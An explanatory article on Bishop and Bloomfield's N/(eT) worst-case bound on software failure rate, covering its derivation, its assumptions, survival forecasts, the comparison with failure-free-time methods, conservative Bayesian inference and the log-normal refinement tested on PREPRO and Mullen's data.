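# Bishop and Bloomfield's worst-case bound on software reliability from estimated residual faults

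## The N/(eT) bound and what it guarantees

The worst-case bound is a result in software reliability theory, the study of how often programs fail. It puts an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate after a period of use, given an estimate of how many faults the program had at the start. Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, of the London consultancy Adelard, published it in 1996. If a program starts with N faults, and its maintainers remove each fault when it first causes a failure, then after operating time T the expected failure rate is at most N/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The formula uses no information about the faults other than their initial number.

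### Faults, failures and reliability growth

A fault is a flaw in a program that makes it fail on some inputs. Software does not wear out, so it fails only when one of those inputs arrives. Failures look random because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use or in testing. A fault's failure rate, written λ, is the number of failures it causes per unit of operating time, and it depends on the profile as much as on the fault. The same mistake may cause several failures a day in code that runs for every transaction, but only one in a century in code that handles a rare combination of sensor readings.

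If maintainers fix faults as failures reveal them, the program fails less and less often. Engineers call this reliability growth, and most models of it fit a curve to the times between past failures and extend the curve forward. In the summary of their 1996 paper on Adelard's publications page, Bishop and Bloomfield accept that this works reasonably well over the short term but say it has little predictive power for usage times orders of magnitude longer than the failure record.

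Suppose a program has run for 100 hours. A fault that causes a failure every ten hours has almost certainly appeared, but one that causes a failure every 10,000 hours has had only about a 1% chance of appearing. By the time the program has run for 10,000 hours, faults of the second kind will account for most of the remaining failures. The first 100 hours of data give almost no information about how many of these faults there are, so the fitted curve's long-term predictions depend mainly on the shape the modeller assumed.

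Models can fit poorly even the data already collected. *Software reliability evaluation of the TROPICO-R switching system* analysed 461 failure reports from a telephone switching system over 27 months and found that two standard growth models had difficulty reproducing the data wherever the trend changed in ways the models did not allow for. More testing helps only slowly. The British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, in its chapter *Software Reliability Evaluation*, warns of "a strong law of diminishing returns" when developers debug by waiting for failures, since the faults still in the program are mostly those that take longest to show.

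Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long term reliability growth prediction*, looked for an upper bound on the failure rate rather than a best estimate.

### Four assumptions

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, set out what the result needs:

- Removing one fault does not change the failure rates of the others.
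- The operational profile is stable, so each fault's failure rate stays constant.
- The faults' failure regions (the sets of inputs on which each causes a failure) are disjoint, so the program's failure rate is the sum of the faults' rates.
- Maintainers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure.

They describe these as relatively standard for reliability modelling. If two failure regions overlap, an input in the overlap produces one program failure where the sum counts two, so the bound is pessimistic if the third assumption fails. Bishop's companion paper from the same year, *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, omits this assumption from its list and treats disjoint failures as the worst case. If any of the other three is wrong, the bound may understate the failure rate. A careless correction can introduce a new fault, and a change in use can send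 far more traffic through code that testing hardly touched. The fourth also assumes that somebody notices the failure, which may not happen when a program returns a wrong but plausible number.

### Deriving the bound

Take a single fault with failure rate λ. Under a stable profile, the probability that it causes no failure during time T, and so remains in the program, is exp(−λT). If it remains, it contributes λ to the program's failure rate from then on. If it has caused a failure, the maintainers have removed it and it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution after time T is therefore

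λ · exp(−λT).

This product is small at both extremes. A fault with a high rate has probably gone already, and a fault with a very low rate may well still be there but hardly matters. Somewhere between lies a worst value. Differentiating with respect to λ gives exp(−λT)·(1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. Substituting that value back gives a maximum of 1/(eT). So whatever the fault's actual rate, its expected contribution after time T cannot exceed 1/(eT). Adding up N such faults gives

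expected failure rate after T ≤ N/(eT).

The derivation is attractive because it doesn't use the faults' actual failure rates, which nobody can measure for faults that haven't been found. The bound also holds if the rates follow some unknown distribution. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) write the expected failure rate as an integral of λ·exp(−λt) over the density of faults at each rate. Since λ·exp(−λt) is at most 1/(et), the integral is at most N/(et). N can also be an expected number of faults, so it need not be a whole number.

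The bound is exact only if every fault has a rate of 1/T, which can be true at only one moment in a program's life. If the rates are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over six powers of ten, then for any T well inside that range the expected failure rate is about N/(13.8T), a fifth of the bound. How far the bound exceeds the expected failure rate depends on how widely real failure rates are spread, which is an empirical question.

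Bishop derives a matching bound for software that runs in discrete tests or demands, where λ is a fault's probability of causing a failure per test and T is the number of tests. A fault survives T tests with probability (1 − λ)^T, so the chance that it causes a failure on the next test is λ(1 − λ)^T. This peaks at λ = 1/(T + 1), and the peak is always below 1/(eT). After ten tests, for example, the peak is 0.0351 and 1/(eT) is 0.0368. For N faults, the probability of failure on the next test is therefore less than N/(eT).

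Suppose a program enters service with ten faults and runs for 10,000 hours. Its expected failure rate is then at most 10/(2.718 × 10,000), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. The defence manual uses the reciprocal, a mean time to failure of at least eT/N, which here is 2,718 hours. Running the program ten times as long lowers the bound on the failure rate tenfold, as does starting with a tenth as many faults. Lowering the bound for the same program to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour would take about 368,000 hours of operation, or 42 years for one copy. A thousand copies in similar use would reach it in a little over two weeks, provided that every failure leads to a correction in all of them.

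Corrections do not always work the first time. Bishop and Bloomfield's 2002 paper allows for this with a parameter d, the number of failures that occur before the maintainers correct a fault. It takes the rate of removal to be λ/d, so the chance that a fault survives time T becomes exp(−λT/d). Replacing T with T/d in the derivation changes the bound to Nd/(eT). If maintainers need three failures on average to correct a fault, the program needs three times the operating time to reach the same bound.

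The substitution is exact when each failure has a 1-in-d chance of leading to a correction, so that d is an average. It is slightly optimistic if every fault takes exactly d failures to correct. For d = 2, the worst expected contribution of one fault is then about 0.84/T, while the formula gives 0.74/T. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in N, but it means the adjusted formula is not strictly a worst case for every pattern of repair.

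### An average rate and an actual one

N/(eT) is an upper bound on the program's expected failure rate. This expected value is an average over many hypothetical histories in which the same program runs for the same length of operation, each time with a fresh random sequence of inputs. Maintainers remove a given fault only in the histories where it causes a failure, so the failure rate can differ from one history to another. An operator's actual program comes from just one history, and its failure rate can be higher than the bound.

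With a single fault, the bound is 1/(eT), and the program's failure rate after time T is either λ or zero.

| Fault's rate λ | Chance that it survives T | Program's rate if it survives, as a multiple of the bound | Expected rate, as a multiple of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/T | 90% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 1/(eT), or 0.37/T | 69% | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 0.5/T | 61% | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| 1/T | 37% | 2.7 | 1.0 |
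| 4/T | 1.8% | 10.9 | 0.20 |

The last two rows are examples from Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), who print an expected rate of 0.05T for the 4/T fault, where the correct value is about 0.07/T. They also remark that for values of λ other than 1/T, the actual rate is much more likely to lie within the bound. This is wrong for a single fault. A fault of rate 1/T maximises the expected rate, but one with a rate between 1/(eT) and 1/T is more likely to survive and put the program's true rate above the bound. If the fault's rate is just above 1/(eT), this happens with probability exp(−1/e), about 0.69, though the excess is negligible. A fault of rate 0.5/T exceeds the bound by more than a third in 61% of histories.

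The remark does hold when there are many faults with the same rate. The total failure rate then clusters around its mean, which lies below the bound unless each fault's rate is 1/T. If all N faults have rate 1/T, each survives with probability 1/e, and the binomial standard deviation of the program's failure rate is √(N · (1/e) · (1 − 1/e))/T, or about 0.48√N/T. The 2002 paper gives it as √N/(eT), or about 0.37√N/T, which is too small. The paper concludes that for large N the actual rate has a 98% chance of being below (N + 2√N)/(eT), but with the correct standard deviation the chance is closer to 94%.

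For the program with ten faults and 10,000 hours, every fault has a rate of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour in the worst case. Four or more faults survive in 53% of histories, which puts the program's failure rate above the bound of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. Seven or more survive in about 3.5%, and the failure rate is then nearly twice the bound or more. N/(eT) is therefore not a limit that the program will almost certainly stay within.

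A good defence of the bound is that an average rate errs on the safe side when used to estimate the probability of surviving a further period t without failure, which is usually what matters in a safety argument. At a known rate λ, this probability is exp(−λt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens. Histories with a lower rate than average therefore gain more survival probability than histories with a higher rate lose. By Jensen's inequality, the average of exp(−λt) over an uncertain λ is never less than exp(−λt) at the average λ. Strigini and Wright (2014), in *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, prove this for systems that face discrete demands and extend it to continuous time.

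If a program starts with one fault of rate 1/T, its expected failure rate after time T is 0.37/T. Putting that rate into the exponential formula gives a probability of 0.69 of surviving a further period T. The true probability is 0.77, because the fault is gone in 63% of histories, where survival is certain, and the chance of survival is 0.37 in the remaining 37%. Using N/(eT) in the formula is therefore pessimistic both because the bound is at least as high as the average rate and because even the average rate understates survival. Bishop and Bloomfield's survival bound of 2002 removes part of this pessimism.

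The reply covers little beyond the chance of no failure. Strigini and Wright note that the same argument gives no general bound on the probability of a particular number of failures. They also warn against ranking systems by their average probability of failure on demand (the chance that a system fails when called upon). A system whose probability of failure on demand is almost certainly close to 10⁻⁴ will survive 1,000 demands with probability 0.905. Another system has a 1% chance of failing on every demand and a 99% chance of never failing. Its average is a hundred times worse, but it survives the same 1,000 demands with probability 0.99. So a lower N/(eT) does not by itself make one program the safer choice for a long mission.

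The average also has to be taken before anyone knows what happened during the period of operation. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list exchange, Bishop (2020) corrected a reader on this point, explaining that the theory is a forward prediction that assumes maintainers fix faults along the way and does not require that no failures occur. The average is lower because it includes histories in which faults caused failures and were removed. Suppose instead that a program certainly began with one fault of rate 1/T and has now run for time T without a failure. The fault is still there, so the program's failure rate is 1/T, which is e times the bound. Reasoning from a record without failures therefore needs a different calculation.

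### Broken assumptions and field data

Real maintenance breaks the bound's assumptions, and Bishop and Bloomfield examined the effects. Bishop later wrote that variations in the operational profile and faults introduced by corrections both produce a saw-tooth pattern, in which the failure rate jumps and then declines again, but that the bound should still hold over periods longer than the fluctuations. A fault introduced by a bad correction at time s has had only T − s in which to cause a failure, so its expected contribution to the failure rate is at most 1/(e(T − s)). This limit is large soon after the correction, but once T is many times s it is close to 1/(eT), and the new fault has much the same effect as if N had been one higher from the start. The bound therefore takes time to hold again after a bad correction, and N must include the faults that maintainers will add.

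*A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (1996), the journal version of Bishop and Bloomfield's work, states in its abstract that predictions "might be relatively insensitive" to such violations over the longer term. The same claim appears in the defence manual without the "might".

The 1996 abstracts report that the bound appears to agree with a wide range of industrial and experimental results, but not every comparison of this kind is a test. In his 2002 paper, Bishop took a reactor-trip program with 12 known faults from an experiment called PODS and measured each fault's failure rate under three input profiles. He then added up λ·exp(−λT) over the 12 faults and found the total below 12/(eT) at every T. This result was guaranteed, because no term can exceed 1/(eT). The exercise does show how far the total falls below the bound for one real set of faults, but it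 cannot test the assumptions about maintenance and use because they are built into the calculation.

Field records are more informative. Bishop plotted the bound against the reliability of a commercial teleswitch. The data came from *Software reliability analysis of three successive generations of a Switching System* (Kaâniche, Kanoun and colleagues, 1994), which studied failure and correction reports from the TROPICO-R family of Brazilian switching systems. He set N 50% higher than the number of faults found. An engineer at the time of release would not have known how many faults would be found later, so the plot is evidence about whether reliability grows as the theory allows, but hardly any evidence about whether anyone could have predicted that growth in advance.

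The teleswitch may also have violated the bound's assumption of a stable profile. Its reliability dropped suddenly after about 0.1 years of use. Bishop guesses that the system was then moving from field trials into full operation, where customers may have used it quite differently, and he accepts that the standard bound does not apply across such a change.

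## Predicting survival: counting faults or counting time without failure

In 2002 Bishop and Bloomfield derived the worst case for a program's survival directly, without using N/(eT) and the exponential formula. They compared it with a method from Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that infers reliability from how long a program has run without failure and needs no fault count.

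### The worst case for survival

If a program starts with one fault of rate λ, the fault is still there after time T with probability exp(−λT), and the program then survives a further period t with probability exp(−λt). Otherwise the fault has gone, and survival is certain. Adding the two cases gives the reliability function

R(t|T) = 1 − exp(−λT) + exp(−λT)·exp(−λt).

As t grows, the last term vanishes and the probability of survival levels off at 1 − exp(−λT), the probability that the fault is gone. For a fault of rate 1/T, this is 0.63. The program may therefore never fail, whereas a program with a constant failure rate eventually will.

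Nobody knows λ, so Bishop and Bloomfield look for the value that makes survival least likely. Setting the derivative of R with respect to λ to zero gives exp(λt) = 1 + t/T, and so

λ = ln(1 + t/T)/t.

At this rate exp(−λt) equals T/(t + T), and exp(−λT) equals (1 + t/T)^(−T/t). Substituting both gives the lower bound

R(t|T) ≥ 1 − [t/(t + T)]·(1 + t/T)^(−T/t).

The worst rate depends on the length t of the forecast period. It is close to 1/T when t is very short, as in the derivation of N/(eT), but falls to 0.69/T for t = T and 0.24/T for t = 10T, because a longer period gives a slow fault more time to cause a failure. The bound therefore tends to zero as t grows, even though the curve for any one fault levels off above zero.

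For t = T, the direct calculation gives a bound of 0.75 and the exponential formula gives 0.69. For t = 10T, they give 0.285 and 0.025, so the direct calculation matters most for long missions.

The 2002 assumptions include that faults do not affect one another, so the probabilities of surviving each fault multiply, and the bound for N faults is the one-fault bound raised to the power N. A program that began with ten faults and has run for 10,000 hours has at least a 70% chance of surviving another 1,000. When Nt is much smaller than T, the bound is close to 1 − Nt/(eT), which is the original failure-rate bound in another form.

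Very high reliability requirements remain impractical to meet. In the worst case, meeting a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, often quoted for critical systems in civil aircraft, would take 10⁹·N/e hours of operation and correction. For N = 1 that is 368 million hours, or about 42,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 42 years to accumulate those hours.

### Programs that may have no faults

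For a small safety-related program the expected number of faults may be below one. An N of 0.1 can mean that one program in ten of this kind contains a fault and the other nine are perfect. Only the faulty one can fail, so the bound becomes

R(t|T) ≥ 1 − N·[t/(t + T)]·(1 + t/T)^(−T/t).

This bound never falls below 1 − N, however long the mission. Bishop and Bloomfield derive it for a program with at most one fault, but it also holds for programs with more, because n faults can reduce the chance of survival by at most n times as much as one fault does.

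N can also be the number of hazardous faults alone. Bishop and Bloomfield mention safety-related systems in which 3 to 10% of faults were hazardous, so a program with ten faults might have an expected 0.3 to 1 hazardous faults.

The guarantee of 1 − N requires no testing. If N is 0.1, then even before anyone has run the program, it has at least a 90% chance of never failing. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the estimate of N. Bishop and Bloomfield are uneasy about this and suggest that it might be wise always to test as if N were 1, even with a strong belief that the program is perfect.

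An engineer who is unsure of N can use its expected value. Suppose zero and four faults are equally likely, so the expected number is two. For t = T, the bound for two faults is 0.75², or 0.56, while the average of the bounds for zero and four faults is 0.66. By Jensen's inequality, using the expected value is more pessimistic than averaging the bounds, whatever the distribution of N.

### Counting time without failure

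Littlewood and Strigini treat the program as a black box with a single unknown failure rate λ. If it has run for time T₀ without failure, the probability of that record is exp(−λT₀), and Bayes' theorem multiplies the observer's prior belief about λ by this factor. To represent an observer with no prior knowledge, they give every possible rate the same weight. This prior is not a true probability distribution, since its total is infinite, but the belief that results from it is: its density is T₀·exp(−λT₀). Averaging exp(−λt) over this density gives

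R(t|T₀) = T₀/(T₀ + t).

A program that has run for time T₀ without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another T₀ without failure. An observer with no other knowledge would need to see 10⁹ hours of failure-free operation to predict a median of 10⁹ hours before the next failure.

Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the flat prior rather unrealistic, but their stronger argument is that a better prior does not justify the claim either. Suppose the requirement is a median of 10⁶ hours and the test lasts only 1,000. They work out which priors from a standard family would be favourable enough, and one of the least demanding already gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving 10⁶ hours before the test starts. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

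Littlewood and Strigini think that combining other kinds of evidence strengthens a claim, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed to justify such a prior. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier products, an observer who began with no view of it should put the chance of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. Building several versions of a program helps less than engineers might hope, because separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its environment, and the description may be wrong.

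Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, stood by this argument but said they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment, such as whether it recognises every failure, had become more important.

### The two forecasts compared

The table gives the probability of surviving a further period t under each method, assuming that no failures occurred during T, so that T₀ = T.

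| Basis of the forecast | t = T | t = 10T | t = 100T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault count, N = 0.1 | 0.975 | 0.928 | 0.905 |
| Fault count, N = 1 | 0.750 | 0.285 | 0.055 |
| Fault count, N = 5 | 0.237 | 0.002 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Time without failure | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.010 |

The N = 1 row is recalculated from the formula because the repository copy of the 2002 paper lists the row's last two entries as 0.265 and 0.55.

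The immediate failure rate is N/(eT) from the fault count and 1/T₀ from the failure-free record. With T = T₀, the fault count gives the lower rate when N is below e (about 2.7), and the failure-free record is the better basis when there are more faults. For an even chance of surviving 1,000 hours, a program with one initial fault needs about 300 hours of operation and a program with five needs about 2,400, while the black-box method requires 1,000 hours without failure.

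Bishop and Bloomfield consider the comparison valid as long as no failure occurs during T. But R(t|T), like N/(eT), is a forecast made before operation begins, and a record without failures changes it. If the program certainly began with one fault, that fault is still there, and at the worst-case rate the program's chance of surviving t is exp(−λt), which equals T/(t + T), Littlewood and Strigini's formula. The whole advantage of the N = 1 row, 0.75 against 0.5, therefore comes from counting repairs that never took place. A later calculation by Strigini and Povyakalo shows that the problem almost disappears when N is well below one.

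### Repairs, failures and beliefs

Both methods need a prior belief. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that, to a Bayesian, an estimate of the fault count N is another kind of prior. This prior is attractive because engineers have several ways to estimate a fault count. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) rightly object that fault numbers are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but the 2002 bound combines the count with a period of operation and correction, and it gives only a limit. A more serious difficulty is that the estimate of N may be wrong, especially when it is below one and there are few or no faults to check it against.

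The fault-count bound also assumes that maintainers fix the program whenever it fails, while the black-box formula assumes that nobody changes it. Littlewood and Strigini have good reason to assume no changes, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault with any failure rate, and they see no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. On this view, T₀ restarts from zero after each repair, so a program that has run for ten years but was corrected last week has a T₀ of one week, whereas the fault-count method would count all ten years.

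A failure therefore weakens the two claims differently. If nobody repairs the program, Littlewood and Strigini's general formula with the flat prior becomes [T₀/(T₀ + t)]^(x + 1), where x is the number of failures and T₀ is now the total time on test. One failure cuts the chance of running for another T₀ without failure from 50% to 25%.

One failure changes nothing in the formula if the program began with an estimated five faults, but it refutes an initial estimate of 0.1, because the program must have had at least one. The method is thus most fragile when N, the estimated number of faults, is small, which is also when its predictions are most attractive. Bishop and Bloomfield accept that claims with N below one need failure-free operation, and that the bound is invalid once maintainers have found more than N faults. They concede that they have no standard way to update N when this happens,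 and propose a Bayesian treatment as future research.

### Doing without a full prior

Classical statistics does not require a prior. If a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is q, it passes n independent demands with probability (1 − q)^n. Rejecting every q for which this probability is below 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about ln(20)/n. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, extend the method to systems whose parts engineers must test separately. For each set of components whose joint failure would make the system fail, they add up the tests on those components, then use the smallest total in place of n.

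If three channels that vote by majority share 3,000 failure-free tests equally and all run the same software, every test counts and the limit is 0.001. If the software differs, a fault common to two channels would have been exposed to only 2,000 tests, and the limit rises to 0.0015. Diversity makes the limit worse here because the method assumes nothing about whether different programs fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022) use linear programming in *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* to find the best division of tests for any arrangement of components.

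An assessor who has a 95% confidence limit still needs an assumption about the remaining 5%. Strigini (2025) gives an example from aviation. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, but the other 10% have one of 10⁻², a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³, almost all of it from the small chance that the design is bad.

Conservative Bayesian inference builds on this reasoning. An assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 99% confidence that the pfd is below some figure, and the calculation finds the worst prior consistent with them. Bishop and Bloomfield joined Littlewood in developing it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an assessor whose confidence that the pfd is below y is 1 − x. Before any testing,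 the worst prior puts probability 1 − x on a pfd of exactly y and the remaining x on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most x + y − xy.

For 99% confidence in a pfd below 0.0005, this comes to 0.0105, about 21 times the original claim. Even a short test lowers the bound, because a system that always fails cannot pass a single demand. In the worst prior, the remaining 1% of probability is now at a pfd low enough for the system to have plausibly passed the test but high enough to raise the bound. After 50 failure-free demands, the bound is 0.000573.

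More testing brings the bound closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the worst prior places all the favourable belief at the edge of the stated range. Bishop and colleagues remove this limit by letting the assessor assign some probability to the system having no faults at all. If 90 of the 99 percentage points go to that possibility, the bound after 1,000 failure-free demands is 0.000032. They think experts are more comfortable judging whether a simple, formally verified design might be entirely correct than whether a complex one has a tiny but positive pfd.

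Strigini and Povyakalo derive a worst-case probability of survival from only a prior probability of fault-freeness and a record without failures. If the prior probability is 0.5, a system has a worst-case chance of more than 80% of surviving for as long as it already has. If the probability of fault-freeness is written as 1 − N, this is the fractional-fault calculation redone for a program that has had no failures. Its results are close to those of the 2002 formula when the program is probably fault-free, and differ more as that probability falls. For t = T, it gives 0.974 at N = 0.1, compared with 0.975 in the table. At N = 0.5 it gives 0.83, compared with 0.875 from the 2002 formula, and at N = 1 it gives zero.

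Strigini and Povyakalo's claim no longer holds after a single failure, because the program then certainly has a fault and the assessor has said nothing about how unreliable it might be in that case. The two researchers defend this as realistic, since operators usually withdraw a supposedly perfect safety product when it fails, and then find the cause.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove a general result that gives the worst-case probability of surviving a chosen number of future demands after any mixture of past successes and failures. Once a failure has occurred, this probability is zero unless the assessor has stated beliefs about at least three ranges of pfd.

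In one of their examples, the assessor wants a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. With a uniform prior over all values of the pfd, this takes 4,602 demands if none fails and 9,229 in total if one does. If the assessor does not commit to a full prior, and states only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of the pfd, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, the totals rise to 46,861 and 52,320.

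They treat repair more strictly than either of the older methods does. They follow Littlewood and David Wright's 1997 result that an assessor should keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. Under the uniform prior, a program that fails on its 4,000th demand then needs another 5,229 successes, whereas it would need only 4,602 if the count restarted after the repair.

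Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found a case in which confidence never recovers after a failure. Their example is a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. If the assessor sets a minimum only for the total probability of failure, one kind of failure can be practically impossible in a good monitor under the worst-case prior. A single failure of that kind then proves the monitor is bad, and no later run of successes can restore confidence. If the assessor sets a minimum for each kind, even one as small as 10⁻¹⁵, confidence can recover after a finite number of demands.

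Other work relaxes the condition that the program must not change. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a joint prior for the failure rates before and after a change, so an assessor who partly knows how the two rates are related can apply evidence from the old version to the new one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new type of system gradually, using its record of safe operation at each scale to justify moving to the next.

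## Fault failure rates: the log-normal bound and changes in use

The bound N/(eT) covers the worst case, in which every fault has a failure rate of 1/T. Real faults are unlikely to all have the same rate. In their 2003 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield calculated how much lower the bound is if the rates follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve.

### Why the rates might be log-normal

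Robert Mullen put forward the argument in 1998. Under the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities tends to follow a bell curve, more or less whatever the distribution of each one. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the product of many such quantities tends to a log-normal distribution. A program reaches a deeply nested piece of code only if a series of branch decisions all go the right way, so the probability of reaching it is a product of many branch probabilities.

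Bishop and Bloomfield built a model on this idea by dividing a program into basic blocks (sequences of statements without a branch). They assumed that each fault sits in one block, is equally likely to be in any of them, and makes a fixed share of that block's executions fail. Fault failure rates then have the same distribution as block execution rates, apart from a constant factor. To see what that distribution looks like, they simulated a branching tree, choosing each branch probability at random between 0 and 1. At a depth of five branches, the execution rates were still skewed. At greater depths, their distribution widened and came closer to a log-normal.

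### The tighter bound

The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rates. With σ = 3, about two-thirds of faults have rates within a factor of 20 of the median, in either direction. The density of faults at rate λ is

N/(√(2π)·σ·λ) · exp(−(ln λ − μ)²/(2σ²)),

where μ is the logarithm of the median rate. Multiplying this density by a fault's expected contribution, λ·exp(−λT), cancels λ, so the program's expected failure rate is

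N/(√(2π)·σ) · ∫ exp(−λT) · exp(−(ln λ − μ)²/(2σ²)) dλ.

This integral has no closed form, but the bell-shaped second factor is never more than 1. Replacing it with 1 leaves the integral of exp(−λT), which is 1/T, and so

expected failure rate after T ≤ N/(√(2π)·σ·T).

Bishop and Bloomfield derive the same result from Hölder's inequality, a standard upper bound on the integral of a product. The result doesn't depend on the median rate, so an engineer needs only N and σ to calculate it.

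Since √(2π) is about 2.507, the new bound is lower than N/(eT) only when σ exceeds 1.084. At σ = 3 it is lower by a factor of about 2.8, so the earlier program with ten faults needs 15 years of operation instead of 42 to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour.

The log-normal bound can be close to the expected failure rate. With σ = 3, numerical integration gives a rate over 90% of the bound when T is near the reciprocal of the median fault rate, but only about a quarter of the bound when T is 100 times longer. An engineer who also knew μ could compute the expected failure rate for any T. Bishop and Bloomfield suggest estimating μ from N, σ and the program's initial failure rate, but a 10% error in a σ of 3 then changes the estimated median fault rate by a factor of more than two. The same error changes the bound by only about 10%, so they consider the bound safer when the parameters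 are uncertain.

The derivation uses only the height of the bell curve's peak. At σ = 3, the density of faults in a log-normal distribution is at most 31% per factor of ten in failure rate, and any other distribution that stays below this density obeys the same bound. The density near a rate of 1/T matters most, because faults with much higher rates have probably been removed and those with much lower rates contribute little. So the bound would still hold if the distribution weren't log-normal, provided that the rates are as widely spread as σ implies.

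### PREPRO, IBM and Stratus

Bishop and Bloomfield tested their assumptions on PREPRO, a C program of about 10,000 lines that the European Space Agency used to compute the parameters of an antenna array. They could switch on its previously recorded faults one at a time. They counted how often each block of code ran under two randomly generated operational profiles, and measured the failure rates of 28 faults.

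The logarithms of the block execution rates had a standard deviation of 2.5 under one profile and 2.4 under the other. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave a p-value of 0.93. This is the probability of a gap at least this large if the rates are log-normal, so it means only that the test found no evidence against that hypothesis. They wrongly describe it as a 93% probability that the rates were log-normal. The p-value is also too high, because they had fitted the curve's mean and spread to the same data.

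The measured values depart markedly from the log-normal curve in both tails. They also have a peak that the curve lacks, because code on the program's main path runs exactly once per test. This peak has little effect on the bound, since faults in code that runs in every test tend to be found early. A poor fit among the faults with the lowest failure rates is more serious for anyone who uses the full log-normal curve to predict long-term reliability.

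A second Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the faulty blocks with all the blocks that could run, and gave a p-value of 42%. With only 28 faults, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The assumption that the same share of executions fails for every fault was wrong, as the share varied by two orders of magnitude. Bishop and Bloomfield reply that an independent factor of this kind adds one more term to the product, and that it varies too little to dominate. They understate their case by comparing a variance of 0.69 for the logarithm of this share with a variance of 2.4 for the execution rates, because 2.4 is the standard deviation and the variance is nearly 6.

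One small program is weak evidence. The values of σ for large programs come from Mullen, who fitted log-normal growth curves to failure records from two Stratus and five IBM operating-system products and found that they fitted better than the alternatives he tried. His estimates of σ run from 2.56 to 3.51, with five of the seven between 3.27 and 3.51. They are consistent, but Mullen inferred them from the way each product's reliability grew, without measuring individual faults.

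Bishop and Bloomfield hoped that engineers could predict σ from a program's structure before release. If a program is a single tree with n branches, it is about log₂(n) branches deep. Real programs are more like a main path that passes through b separate trees, so the depth is nearer log₂(n/b). From the simulation, they concluded that σ is 0.84 times the square root of the depth.

The constant in the published formula should be 1.0. The published value comes from multiplying by a conversion factor instead of dividing by it. The correct value also follows from the model, because the natural logarithm of a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1. For PREPRO, with about 600 branches and up to ten trees, the published formula gives a σ of 2.05 to 2.57 and the corrected one gives 2.4 to 3.0. For an operating system with 100,000 branches and up to 100 trees, the published formula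 gives 2.7 to 3.4 and the corrected one gives 3.2 to 4.1.

The corrected formula reproduces Mullen's values only if operating systems have between about 20 and 1,000 trees. This is not implausible, but nobody counted the trees, so the agreement only weakly supports the model. Overestimating σ makes the bound too low, so an engineer would do better to use a value from the bottom of the observed range. With σ = 2.5, the log-normal bound is lower than N/(eT) by a factor of 2.3.

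### Later evidence on the spread

Later data support a wide spread of failure rates more clearly than they support the log-normal shape. In *Metrics of Risk Associated with Defects Rediscovery*, Miranskyy, Davison and Reesor (2011) studied how many times customers of a large enterprise product rediscovered each known defect over four releases. Log-normal, Pareto and geometric models did not fit the counts adequately, so the researchers used a more flexible heavy-tailed distribution. Rediscoveries also depend on how many customers use a feature and how soon they install the fix, so the counts are only an indirect measure of failure rates.

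*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) proposes a rival model in which each fault's failure rate is a fixed fraction of the one before, so the rates are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Nagel and Skrivan's experiment in *Software reliability* is consistent with this model. They ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs and found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely, and that the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell almost linearly as they corrected successive errors. The Shape of Code blog post *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026) reports that one mistake caused about 80% of the wrong outputs in Nagel and Skrivan's programs and another caused 16%.

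An earlier Shape of Code post, from 2017, looks at how often randomly generated C programs triggered each known fault in the gcc compiler. The sum of two exponential curves fitted the counts, but the post does not compare this fit with a log-normal one.

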